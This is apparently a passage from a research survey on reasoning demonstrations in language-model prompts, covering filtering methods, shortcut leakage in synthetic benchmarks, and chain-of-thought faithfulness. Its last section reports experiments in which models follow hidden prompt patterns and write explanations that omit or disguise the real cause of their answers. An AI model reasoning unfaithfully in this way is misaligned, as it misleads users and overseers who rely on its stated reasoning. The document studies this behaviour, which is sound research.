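Recent models accept prompts with far more than five examples, but writing hundreds of reasoning traces by hand would be slow. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) compared human-written and model-written reasoning in prompts with 3 to 300 demonstrations. The model-written reasoning generally did better across three Claude models.

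The best-known method for producing so many traces is reinforced in-context learning, the answer filter that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2024. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) say that it outperformed ordinary in-context learning, which they define as using questions with answers only, over a wide range of prompt sizes. As they describe it, the result shows that reasoning helps, but not that a model's reasoning is better than a person's. *From Observation to Intervention*, however, says that this family of methods outperforms human annotation.

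Honda and colleagues also found that using many demonstrations rather than a few rarely mattered for GPT-4.1. They tested the model on BIG-Bench Hard, GSM8K, GPQA and a subset of MATH. Using many improved the score by more than one percentage point on only eight tasks, all from BIG-Bench Hard.

Chung and colleagues compared several sources of reasoning at this scale, using 16 to 128 demonstrations, mainly from the geometry and number theory sections of MATH. The ground truth was the dataset's own solutions. For the Qwen3 reasoning models, they used unfiltered first traces because these models rarely got the training problems wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models, they used the separate sets with right and wrong answers.

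In Chung and colleagues' main experiment, self-generated traces consistently beat both the dataset's solutions and traces from a stronger model. The advantage over the dataset's solutions was smaller for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B. They conclude that stronger models can make better use of unfamiliar solutions.

They then repeated the comparison on a new sample of examples, averaging over five random orders. These are the results for number theory, in percent, with Qwen3-14B as the stronger model:

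| Demonstrations | Qwen3-8B, dataset | Qwen3-8B, own | Qwen3-8B, stronger model | Qwen3-14B, dataset | Qwen3-14B, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83.5 | 83.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| 32 | 85.2 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 88.1 | 92.2 |
| 64 | 88.0 | 91.1 | 88.2 | 88.9 | 93.3 |
| 128 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 81.2 | 91.2 | 94.4 |

Self-generated reasoning beat the dataset's solutions in all eight comparisons. At 128 demonstrations, it reduced Qwen3-14B's error rate by more than a third. Chung and colleagues present these results as support for their earlier conclusions, but the results contradict the claim that the advantage shrinks as models get stronger, since it averaged 3.7 points for Qwen3-14B and only 1.8 for Qwen3-8B. The results also contradict the claim that a model's own traces are always best, because Qwen3-8B did better with the stronger model's traces at 16 and 32 demonstrations.

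On geometry problems, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B both scored higher with their own traces that ended in wrong answers than with the dataset's correct solutions. Llama scored about 36% with its own traces and between 22% and 33% with the dataset's solutions, depending on how many the prompt included. For Qwen, the difference was 0.7 to 3.1 points. A trace with a wrong answer may be correct until a mistake near the end, so it can still show a usable method. But such traces exist only for problems that the model got wrong at least once, so the two kinds of prompt may have contained different questions.

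When the demonstrations used the dataset's solutions, Llama's scores also depended heavily on the order of the demonstrations. With 32 demonstrations, the standard deviation over the five orders was 8 points, compared with 1 point for Llama's own traces. Reordering the demonstrations doesn't change the geometry they contain, so part of the loss may have a more trivial cause, such as answers in a form that the marking script couldn't parse.

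To test how much the dataset's reasoning contributed, they also kept every question and answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. With 16 demonstrations, this did not hurt either Qwen3 model. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-8B's geometry score by 1.3 points and Qwen3-14B's by 2.5 (6 and 12 problems out of 479). The steps in the dataset's solutions therefore seem to help a little when there are many demonstrations, but the gap between dataset and self-generated traces was often larger than the gain from giving each problem its own solution.

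### Filtering by answer and by transfer

*From Observation to Intervention* compares hand-written demonstrations with two kinds of filtered ones. The first kind only has to reach the right answer. The second must also use reasoning that works on similar problems, which should exclude demonstrations that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

Suppose a model gets 15, the right answer to the bus problem (18 − 7 + 4), by adding 7 + 4 + 4. An answer filter keeps the trace. The stricter check turns the trace into a short program and runs it with the numbers from the lamp problem (40, 12 and 9). The program returns 12 + 9 + 9 = 30, but the right answer is 37, so the check discards the trace.

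In the experiments, a language model wrote each program and adapted it to three similar training problems, changing only the inputs. The researchers call this an intervention because it applies one problem's reasoning to another. On mathematics, they kept a trace only if the program gave the right answer to all three problems. For Llama-3-8B, 86% of the mathematics training problems had usable traces after the answer filter, and 52% did after the intervention filter. The check can still miss faulty reasoning if the model corrects the trace's mistakes while writing the program.

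The hand-written demonstrations came from earlier papers, including the eight arithmetic problems by Wei and colleagues. The table also gives the score when the model received only a request to reason, with no demonstrations. GSM-Symbolic P1 contains GSM8K problems with new names, new numbers and an added clause. DROP consists of questions about passages of text, and the last three tasks are from BIG-Bench Hard. All figures are percentages.

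| Model and benchmark | No demonstrations | Hand-written | Answer-filtered | Intervention-filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM-Symbolic P1 | 54.1 | 58.5 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, DROP | 74.9 | 76.5 | 75.0 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Object Counting | 73.2 | 86.0 | 77.6 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Date Understanding | 70.8 | 73.2 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
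| Llama-3-8B, Word Sorting | 52.8 | 54.0 | 50.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 81.9 | 87.0 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Symbolic P1 | 67.9 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DROP | 74.7 | 79.2 | 72.7 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Object Counting | 76.8 | 77.2 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Date Understanding | 75.2 | 79.2 | 75.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Word Sorting | 22.0 | 29.2 | 22.0 | 24.4 |

On mathematics, answer-filtered demonstrations beat hand-written ones by about 3 to 5 points. On the other tasks, hand-written demonstrations beat answer-filtered ones in seven of the eight comparisons. The biggest difference is on Date Understanding, where Llama scored 73.2% with hand-written demonstrations and 53.6% with answer-filtered ones. Llama scored 70.8% without any demonstrations, so the hand-written ground-truth reasoning raised its score by only 2.4 points. Most of the gap comes from the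 answer-filtered demonstrations, which lowered the score by 17.2 points.

The researchers also tested two reasoning models on mathematics, and both did better with answer-filtered demonstrations than with hand-written ones. Hand-written demonstrations lowered Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K from 87.9% with no demonstrations to 84.4%, while answer-filtered ones raised it to 90.0% and intervention-filtered ones to 94.5%.

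The intervention filter beat the answer filter in every row of the table, although on GSM8K the difference is no bigger than the variation between filtering runs with different random seeds. The two columns also differ in format, because the intervention-filtered demonstrations include the program as well as the text. With the programs removed, Llama averaged 68.9% on the five mathematics benchmarks, practically the same as its 68.8% with answer-filtered text, while Qwen2.5-7B averaged 84.2%, compared with 81.0% for answer-filtered text. When both sets of demonstrations included programs, the stricter intervention filter raised Llama's score by 3.5 points and Qwen's by 4.5. It therefore seems to select better reasoning, but how much that helps depends on the model and the format of the demonstrations.

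### Retrieval, labels and style

*From Observation to Intervention* uses the same hand-written demonstrations for every test question in a task, but selects self-generated demonstrations separately for each question. It draws them from a pool of several thousand solved training problems, choosing those with the most similar wording to the test question. Higher scores with self-generated demonstrations could therefore come from better-matched questions.

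A control experiment suggests that much of Llama's lead on GSM8K comes from the size of its demonstration pool. When the researchers randomly cut its answer-filtered pool from 6,427 problems to 3,913, its score fell from 81.88% to 79.15%, close to the 79.00% it scored with hand-written demonstrations. Llama had written every trace in the smaller pool too, so writing its own reasoning can't by itself explain the original lead of 2.9 points. Qwen2.5-7B's lead also shrank with its pool. When the researchers required a trace to work on five similar problems instead of three, the pool fell from 4,239 problems to 2,417 and the GSM8K score fell from 91.7% to 87.8%, close to the 87.0% with hand-written demonstrations. On the hardest version of GSM-Symbolic, however, Llama kept a lead of 3.2 points with the smaller pool.

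GSM8K's training problems come with human-written solutions, so the researchers could have settled the question with a simple control: retrieving the same problems with those solutions instead of the model's.

Similar questions don't always make good examples, either. Chung and colleagues found that, averaged over five models, the most similar examples led to worse results on reasoning tasks than the least similar ones or an unselected set. In one test problem, the task was to find a length in a right-angled triangle with a line drawn from the right angle to the opposite side. The retrieved example was also about right-angled triangles, but it relied on 60-degree angles that the test problem didn't have. Retrieval can therefore make self-generated demonstrations look better or worse than they are.

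The pool had a more basic problem on the three BIG-Bench Hard tasks, because its examples came from DROP. A model that had to calculate a date was shown questions about historical passages, while the hand-written demonstrations were about calculating dates. The researchers attribute the poor results to this mismatch, and a separate experiment supports their explanation. With examples from CommonsenseQA, answer-filtered demonstrations scored 0.8 points higher than hand-written ones on CommonsenseQA itself, but 12 and 20 points lower on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks about sports and wordplay. The mismatch can't explain everything, because answer-filtered demonstrations also scored lower than hand-written ones on DROP itself, by 1.5 points for Llama and 6.5 for Qwen.

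The use of answer labels is another difference. Filtering traces by their answers removes some faulty ones, but it also removes the problems that the model couldn't solve, so the remaining examples are easier on average. The advantage of self-generated reasoning doesn't seem to depend on labels. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, explanations of wrong answers did almost as well as explanations of right ones, and Chung and colleagues didn't filter the first traces in their number theory experiment. However, Qwen3 solves most of those problems, so a filter would have changed little. It could matter more for models that make more mistakes.

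No study matched the two kinds of reasoning for length or style, which often differ a lot. GPT-4's medical traces were longer than the clinicians'. Dataset solutions also contain material meant for human readers. For example, the printed solution to Chung and colleagues' triangle problem mentions another way to find the longest side, reaches the answer, and then solves the whole problem again by a different method. This may help a student, but a model that imitates it has more chances to make a mistake.

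The order of the examples can matter as much as who wrote them. Chung and colleagues arranged 64 dataset solutions so that the topics changed gradually, which raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 75.4% to 80.8%. That gain is larger than most of the differences between human and self-generated reasoning, so a comparison that uses only one order is weak evidence.

The comparisons that best isolate the effect of the reasoning's source are the single swaps in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, and the unfiltered Qwen3 traces of Chung and colleagues. In these, self-generated reasoning mostly did as well as ground truth or slightly better, so on similar tasks ground-truth reasoning does not generally produce higher scores than self-generated reasoning and may produce scores a few points lower. The advantage comes from model-written text as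 a whole, including its length and style, not from any particular quality of the reasoning.

The models could already do all of these tasks to some extent. Ground-truth reasoning should help most when a model can't produce a correct trace by itself, and none of these studies tested that. Whether a model can generate its own demonstrations then depends on the task. In the experiments by Zhou, Tao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 got 7.2% of base-9 sums right without demonstrations. If every attempt had that chance of success, ten attempts per sum would solve about half of the sums at least once, so an answer filter would have plenty of traces to choose from. On the longer action codes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.0%, so a filter would have had almost nothing to keep. Three correct demonstrations raised its score to 9.2%.

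## Synthetic tasks that show what demonstrations give away

When correct demonstrations raise a model's score, as they did for GPT-3.5 on the longer action codes, the model may have learned the method from them, or it may have picked up a regularity in both the demonstrations and the test questions that happens to lead to the right answer. These explanations are hard to tell apart on a benchmark that people wrote, because nobody knows every regularity in it.

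They are easier to separate on a synthetic task, where a program generates both the problems and their correct solutions. Researchers can lengthen the problems, reorder the facts or change the rule while keeping everything else the same. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, add that newly generated problems are unlikely to be in a model's training data, whereas fixed benchmarks may well be. But programs produce more repetitive output than people do, so a carelessly written generator can leak more than a hand-written benchmark.

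### Five kinds of structure leakage

| What the demonstrations reveal | How a model can exploit it | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | It puts its answer where the marking script looks | Use demonstrations from an unrelated task with the same format |
| Number of steps | It stops after as many steps as the examples took | Test on problems that need more or fewer steps |
| Choice of method | It applies the demonstrated method without checking that it fits | Mix in similar-looking problems that need another method |
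| Position of the answer | It copies whatever stands in that position | Shuffle the facts |
| Elimination of candidates | It avoids answers that the examples rule out | Count the answers that remain and recalculate the score for guessing |

The format test works because examples from an unrelated task can't show a model how to solve the task being tested. If solved questions about capital cities raise a model's score on logic puzzles as much as solved logic puzzles do, the gain comes from format alone.

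A model's score is inflated as a measure of taught ability when the model gains points from the position of the answer or by elimination, because it gets those points without carrying out the method. Being shown the method or the number of steps can also raise the score, but that does not necessarily inflate it.

Preventing one kind of leakage can cause another. Wong and colleagues' rule that no test answer may match an example's answer was a sensible precaution for physical quantities with many possible values. But on a task with only four possible answers, the same rule would reveal the right answer by elimination if three examples all had different answers.

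### Copying from a fixed position

Here is a demonstration for a two-hop puzzle, in which the model has to combine two facts:

> Facts: Cleo lives with Dan. Dan is a pilot. Eva lives with Finn. Finn is a nurse. Gus lives with Hana. Hana is a judge. Ira lives with Jo. Jo is a baker.
> Question: What is the job of the person Ira lives with?
> Reasoning: Ira lives with Jo. Jo is a baker.
> Answer: baker

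The facts form four chains of two sentences each. Suppose the program always puts the relevant chain last, in both the demonstrations and the test. A model can then score 100% by ignoring the question, copying the last two facts as its reasoning and giving the last word as its answer. Checking its reasoning wouldn't expose this shortcut, because the two copied sentences are the correct proof.

Adding more demonstrations of this kind doesn't help. In the Bayesian theory, a demonstration shifts the odds between two methods only if it is more likely under one than the other, and these are equally likely under reasoning and copying.

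If the program puts the four chains in random order, the last one is relevant a quarter of the time, so the copying rule scores 25%. Shuffling all eight sentences separately lowers this to 12.5%, but a model that looks for the last job mentioned still gets 25%.

A real model might copy on some questions and reason on others. Let c be the share of questions on which it copies, and a its accuracy when it reasons. Then

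score with the relevant chain last = c + (1 − c) · a

score with the chains shuffled = c/4 + (1 − c) · a

Shuffling lowers the score by three quarters of c, the share of questions on which the model copied. If the score falls from 90% to 60%, the model copied on 40% of the questions and got about 83% of the others right.

This calculation assumes that the order of the chains doesn't affect how well the model reasons, which may not be true of weak models. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) gave LLaMA2-7B, an older open model, two-hop problems with the facts in random order. Adding one irrelevant chain halved the probability the model gave the right answer, as would happen if it picked one of the two chains at random. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly trained models on a similar question about the birth years of three people. Even with 8 billion parameters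 and a trillion tokens of training text, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. If such a model scored 100% on the puzzle above, copying would be the most likely explanation.

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, designed the SYNTH dataset to rule out shortcuts of this sort. Each puzzle has four chains, one for each combination of two verbs and two professions. In one puzzle, Christopher agrees with a student, Tiffany agrees with a plumber, Mary hangs out with a student and James hangs out with a plumber. The text splits each chain into two facts, such as "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and "Danielle is a student". The question is who hangs out with a student. Two people match the verb and two match the profession, but only Mary matches both.

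The symmetry makes it easy to calculate what partial strategies would score. A model that uses only the verb, or only the profession, gets 50%. One that picks any of the four people who start a chain gets 25%. These are the results with 16 demonstrations, in percent:

| Model | Answers only | Reasoning before the answer | Reasoning after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 | 29.6 | 40.2 |
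| GPT-3 | 49.5 | 47.1 | 51.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 54.8 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 | 86.9 | 81.1 |

GPT-3 did no better than a model that reads only half the question, even with 16 correct proofs in its prompt. OPT, an open model from Meta, did worse with reasoning than without it, and only text-davinci-002 gained much from it.

The last column helps separate the effect of seeing correct reasoning from the effect of writing it. When a model answers first, the explanation it writes afterwards can't influence its answer. Yet text-davinci-002 still gained 9 points this way, compared with 15 when it reasoned first. Those 9 points must come from the reasoning in the demonstrations, though the exact share is uncertain because only three random sets of demonstrations were used. In Wei and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, by contrast, reasoning placed after the answer added almost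 nothing.

The models' mistakes suggest that they learned the form of the reasoning more easily than the task. One puzzle asks who punches a typist, and the output reads "Because Jonathan is a typist and James punches Jonathan, the answer is James". This follows the demonstrated form exactly, and James does punch Jonathan, but Jonathan is a tailor in the puzzle. The right answer is Richard, who punches Daniel, a typist.

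### Showing which method to use

Every problem in PrOntoQA, Saparov and He's dataset of generated proofs, uses the same rule of logic. For example, if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. A single demonstration can therefore reveal the rule, but it cannot reveal which fact to use next, because that depends on the question.

Suppose a model has to decide whether Fae is herbivorous and has already derived that Fae is a carnivore. The premises are that carnivores are not herbivorous and that carnivores are mammals. Both permit a valid step, but the second leads away from the answer. Saparov and He found that GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 were good at taking single valid steps and bad at choosing between them. After a wrong choice, they often failed to complete the proof. The results were similar when the demonstrations showed a systematic search through the options.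 The models went wrong much less often when the premises were true in the real world, which suggests that they relied partly on information about animals from training.

A model could also reach the right answer without the proof. In the dataset's printed example, the statement to judge is "Fae is not herbivorous", and the only sentence about herbivores is "Every carnivore is not herbivorous". Matching the wording of these two sentences is enough to answer "true", which is correct. Saparov and He therefore add distractor sentences. A sentence saying that some other animal is herbivorous, for example, would make word matching unreliable.

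PrOntoQA uses only one deduction rule, so it cannot test whether a model chooses the right rule by itself. In 2023, Saparov and other co-authors extended it to a full set of deduction rules and to proofs that combine them. In the new dataset, PrOntoQA-OOD (for "out of distribution"), test problems can differ in kind from the examples, so an evaluator could, for instance, demonstrate one rule and test another. But using the dataset doesn't guarantee such a test. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* took the test question from the same generated series as the examples, of which there were usually eight. If the whole series uses one rule, as seems likely, the examples show the model which rule to use.

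Stechly and colleagues varied how closely the demonstrated method fitted the test. Their main task was Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about moving blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. They used 261 especially easy problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solution is to find the block that belongs at the bottom and add the others in order. These are the percentages of correct plans:

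| Demonstrations | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| None, with "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Various Blocksworld problems, plans only | 13.7 | 16.4 | 6.1 |
| Various problems, with a check that each move is allowed | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Various problems, with a method for all of Blocksworld | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Stacking problems, plans only | 18.0 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
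| Stacking problems, with a method for stacking | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

In the fourth row, the demonstrations explain after every move why it was allowed and how the blocks are now arranged. This kind of explanation is correct and would apply to any planning problem, but it doesn't show how to choose a move, and it helped very little or lowered the score. The method that works for every Blocksworld problem, putting every block on the table and then building the stacks, raised GPT-4's score by more than 40 points.

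In Stechly and colleagues' results, the most important factor was whether the demonstrations contained a usable method. Claude 3 Opus did better with the general method than with the stacking method, and GPT-4-Turbo did almost equally well with either. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the most specific demonstrations came close to the best result.

The plans-only rows help rule out format and problem type as explanations for the score. Their examples of stacking problems show both just as clearly but leave out the reasoning, and GPT-4 scored only 8.8% with them. About 50 points of its 59.3% therefore depend on the written method, so 59.3% greatly overstates GPT-4's ability to devise a way to stack blocks.

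### Showing how many steps to take

The same figure has a different problem as a measure of the ability that demonstrations teach. The examples used stacks of two or three blocks, while the test included stacks of up to 20. Both written methods work for any number of blocks, and an ordinary planning program solves every problem. But the models' accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew, whichever demonstrations they had.

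An average over all heights hides this. Suppose the test has equally many problems of each height from 3 to 20, and a model solves everything up to 12 blocks and nothing above. It scores 56%. The same model would score 100% on a test that stopped at 12 blocks and zero on one that started at 13. Researchers who claim that a model has learned a method from its demonstrations should therefore report accuracy separately for each number of steps.

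Stechly and colleagues found the same pattern on two of three other tasks they gave GPT-4-Turbo. The exception was tracking whether a coin is heads up after several people in turn flip it or leave it alone. With demonstrations from earlier work, the model made no mistakes on problems of up to four steps, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until problems reached 31 steps. But this task requires little more than counting the flips, and average accuracy was 95.7% when the model was just asked to think step by step, compared with 98.9% with demonstrations.

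Another task was to join the last letters of a list of words. Demonstrations helped with short lists, but on long ones accuracy fell back to what the model managed without reasoning. The answers still looked better than before, because they usually had the right letters in the wrong order or number. The demonstrations had apparently taught the model what an answer should look like. Scoring with partial credit would have shown an improvement.

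The third task was to simplify expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Demonstrations helped only when the prompt mentioned this restriction. Without that information, the model scored 56.1% when asked to think step by step and 50.4% with demonstrations. When the prompt included it, the scores were 42.8% and 69.3%, respectively.

GPT-4-Turbo and four other models correctly solved all 118 arithmetic problems that combine two single digits, using any of the four operations, to give another single digit within the task's range. Stechly and colleagues infer that accumulating errors cannot explain the failures on long expressions, and that the models must have failed to learn the procedure. This inference is too strong, because the check rules out bad arithmetic but not other mistakes in carrying out the method. At every step, a model also has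 to find the innermost brackets and copy out the rest of the expression. If it did that correctly 97% of the time, it would still get only about 54% of 20-step problems right.

Models sometimes solve problems much longer than those in their examples, as Codex did in the column-addition experiment by Zhou and colleagues. The very detailed traces in that experiment may have left the model less to work out.

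The Blocksworld models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But more recent work has found that models can also pick up the number of steps during training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) trained a small model on problems that move each letter in a string 13 places along the alphabet, then do the same again. It then gave the model a problem with only one move, where AABD should become NNOQ. The model wrote four unnecessary letters and then NNOQ, but gave AABD as its answer. That is the right answer to the two-step problem, because moving a letter 13 places twice brings it back to where it started.

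*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on synthetic logic problems and tested them on deeper ones. Their accuracy fell to chance at about three times the training depth. Both papers concern training, so they don't establish how far a current model can extend a method it has seen only in a prompt.

### Ruling out candidates

The graph-tracking experiment in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* lets us measure elimination. Its demonstrations give answers without reasoning, so the results are about examples in general rather than ground-truth traces in particular.

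In the basic version, a program places 16 fruits on a hidden four-by-four grid. The model receives a list of the fruits that a random walk visits as it moves from each place to a neighbouring one. It then receives six pairs of fruits, in which the second is always two places to the right of the first, and has to complete a seventh pair. Each demonstration is a complete puzzle with the fruits in new places.

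A four-by-four grid allows eight moves of two places to the right, and together they use every fruit once. The six example pairs use 12 fruits and the question uses another, so the answer must be one of the remaining three. By choosing among those three, a model can have a 1 in 3 chance of being right, instead of 1 in 16, without using the grid's layout. Correct reasoning in the demonstrations wouldn't remove this clue, because the clue comes from the test question's own pairs.

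The demonstrations evidently taught the models to use it. As the number of demonstrations increased, the models chose one of the three remaining fruits more often. The researchers therefore split accuracy into two factors:

accuracy = (share of answers among the three remaining fruits) × (accuracy within that share)

A model that only eliminates gets at most 1 × 1/3, or 33%. With demonstrations, accuracy within the share exceeded one third, by a modest amount for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and by a large amount for commercial models such as GPT-6.1-Terra and Gemini-3.8-Flash. They must also have used some information about the grid.

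One third may be slightly too low a baseline, though. In the paper's printed prompt, the walk passes through only 15 of the 16 fruits, and the missing one is among the three candidates. The answer always appears in the walk, so a model could rule out the missing fruit and guess between the other two, with a 50% chance of being right.

In a second control, which doesn't depend on this calculation, the researchers shuffled the walk in the test question. This removes the information about which fruits are neighbours but leaves the pairs unchanged. Three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters did almost as well as before, so most of their gain from demonstrations probably came from elimination. The commercial models did clearly worse with the shuffled walk. GPT-6.1-Terra's best accuracy, above 80%, is also far higher than elimination alone could achieve.

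The Qwen3 models mostly did not learn to navigate from the demonstrations, but an evaluator who looked only at the rising scores would have concluded that the demonstrations had taught all of these models to navigate.

### Reasoning for the test question itself

The most extreme leak is a prompt that contains reasoning for the test question itself. Even a partial trace gives the model some of the steps. In the lamp problem, "40 − 12 = 28" would leave only the last addition. A solved problem nearly identical to the test question, like those Singh and colleagues removed, is a milder form of the same leak.

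Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, developed a way to find where a trace reveals its answer. One model, the provider, writes a trace for a problem. The researchers cut the trace into ten parts of similar length and show a weaker model, the receiver, the first part, then the first two, and so on. At each stage, the receiver either has to answer immediately or may continue the reasoning first. They used three providers and four receivers, all open reasoning models, and counted only the verbal reasoning as part of the trace.

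On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the receivers scored between 16% and 46% by themselves, while the providers scored between 70% and 84%. With a provider's complete trace in the prompt, the average gap shrank to 0.2 percentage points, so the receivers' scores essentially measured the providers' ability.

When the receivers had to answer immediately, they were evidently reading the answer off the trace. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a script can find the first part of a trace that contains the right one. Among cases where the provider was right and the receiver was right at some stage, the receiver first succeeded at or after that part 94.5% of the time. The receivers' curves also nearly coincided, even though some of these models are much better at mathematics than others.

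The script can mistake an unrelated number in a trace for a leaked answer. If the answer is 60, for example, it would count an angle of 60 degrees as a leak. Such errors make leaks seem earlier than they are, so the true share of successes after the leak may be somewhat below 94.5%.

On other benchmarks, success depended less on the trace stating the answer. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. There, 64.4% of first successes came before the trace stated the answer, as the receivers already knew some of the material and could also guess among the ten options. ZebraLogic consists of puzzles about who lives in which house and what they own, so each answer has many components. About 40% of first successes came before the complete answer, but by then the trace had stated 83% of the components on average. Looking only for complete answers would have missed most of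 this leakage. For both benchmarks, Cheng, Chen and colleagues used another language model to find the leaks, and its judgments matched theirs in all 100 cases they checked.

When the receivers could continue reasoning, the AIME result reversed, and 88.1% of first successes came before the answer appeared. This figure may overstate how much partial traces help, because it includes problems the receiver could solve without them. Each receiver also had up to ten chances at a first success, so some successes may have been luck.

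A narrower analysis avoids the first objection. Cheng, Chen and colleagues selected 494 cases in which the receiver failed when given no trace but succeeded when given a partial trace that stopped before the answer. In about half of these, the partial trace mainly provided an approach, such as a way to set up the equations. In most of the others, it already contained an intermediate result. This resembles the difference between showing a method and doing part of the work. However, a language model labeled the cases, and it agreed with the researchers in only 42 of 50.

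An evaluator could apply the same approach to ordinary demonstrations by shortening the demonstrated traces part by part and looking for the point at which the model's score rises. A sudden rise when a certain fact first appears would be reason to check whether that fact gives away more than the method.

Borrowed reasoning can also lower scores. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) gave seven models reasoning traces written by four others. On GSM8K, correct traces repaired 73% of the receivers' mistakes on average. They also had each of the four models rewrite its own trace to contain a fatal error and omit the answer. These traces made the receivers fail 49% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The size of the effect depended mostly on which model wrote the faulty trace. On average, traces by Phi4-Reasoning misled the receivers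 in 77% of cases, and those by a DeepSeek-R1 model in 15%.

Two of the results for Gemma2-2B, the smallest receiver, are hard to reconcile. With traces in its prompt, it gave the same answer as the provider on 96% of all 1,319 GSM8K questions, or all but about 50. But in the test of how many mistakes correct traces repair, it still failed on 36% of 793 questions, or about 285, even though the providers had answered all of them correctly. The two tests must have differed in some way, perhaps because the traces included the final answer only in the first. If so, stating the answer would explain much of the apparent success.

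## Whether the written reasoning determines the answer, and what that means for scores

A model that takes its answer from elsewhere in the prompt can still write out a correct solution. On the lamp problem, it might find 37 in a leaked trace and then write that 40 − 12 = 28 and 28 + 9 = 37. Its output would look the same as that of a model that had done the sums. Both would get full marks, although only the second would have shown that it can solve the problem.

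### Faithful, correct and convincing

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a written reasoning trace reflects the process that produced the answer. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), separates it from correctness and from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the trace. The lamp problem shows how faithfulness and correctness can come apart:

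| What the model writes | Where its answer comes from | Steps | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 − 12 = 28, 28 + 9 = 37, so 37 | These sums | Correct | Yes |
| 40 − 12 = 28, 28 + 9 = 37, so 37 | A hint in the prompt | Correct | No |
| 40 − 12 = 38, 38 + 9 = 47, so 47 | These sums | Faulty | Yes |
| 40 − 12 = 38, 38 + 9 = 47, so 37 | Some unwritten route | Faulty | No |

A script that checks only answers rejects the trace that ends in 47 and accepts the other three, though someone reading quickly might find all four convincing.

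*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both kinds of unfaithfulness. A model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 might write that the longest side is 16, but then add the correct length, 13, to the other two and correctly answer 30. The paper also describes an experiment that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table for sums of about that size, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as taught in school.

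Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on those steps, and the trace leaves out no important cause. The trace doesn't have to describe every calculation inside the network. They would also like the steps to be logically sound, but concede that a faithful trace can contain bad reasoning if the model really reasoned that way.

### What a correct demonstration cannot show

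Correct demonstrations can lead a model to write better traces, but whether the model uses its trace depends on the second factor in the earlier formula, p(y | x, r, D). If it answers from the question and the demonstrations alone, then

p(y | x, r, D) = p(y | x, D)

for every trace r, and the reasoning makes no difference to the answer. A demonstration can't rule this out. It shows a trace and an answer that agree, but the text would be the same if its writer had known the answer first and added the working later.

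Suppose every demonstration is a multiple-choice question with correct reasoning, and the right option is always (A). A model could continue the pattern by working out each answer or by choosing (A). Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues tested this kind of pattern by reordering the options so that the right one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on the test question too, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the bias favored a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it. Biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

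A pattern like this can raise a score, as the copying rule does in the two-hop puzzle, but it can also lower one. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right when it reasons, but follows the pattern and picks (A) on a fifth of them. It scores 76% if (A) is always right in the test as well, and 61% if the right answers are spread evenly over the options, though the reasoning in the demonstrations is equally correct in both cases.

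Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a more visible pattern. They put a black square next to the right option in a set of easy solved examples, and next to a possibly wrong option in the test question. They looked only at cases where a model switched to the marked option, and used a judge model to check whether the written reasoning acknowledged the square's influence. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases, a Gemini reasoning model's in 35% and a Qwen reasoning model's in 17%. Among models without reasoning training, the highest rate was 3%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

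In one response, the Gemini model wrote that its calculation pointed to (A) but that it had to choose the marked option. This trace is faithful. (A) was probably correct, and if so, the calculation was also correct and the answer was wrong only because the model followed the examples. In this case, the demonstrations make the score understate what the model can work out.

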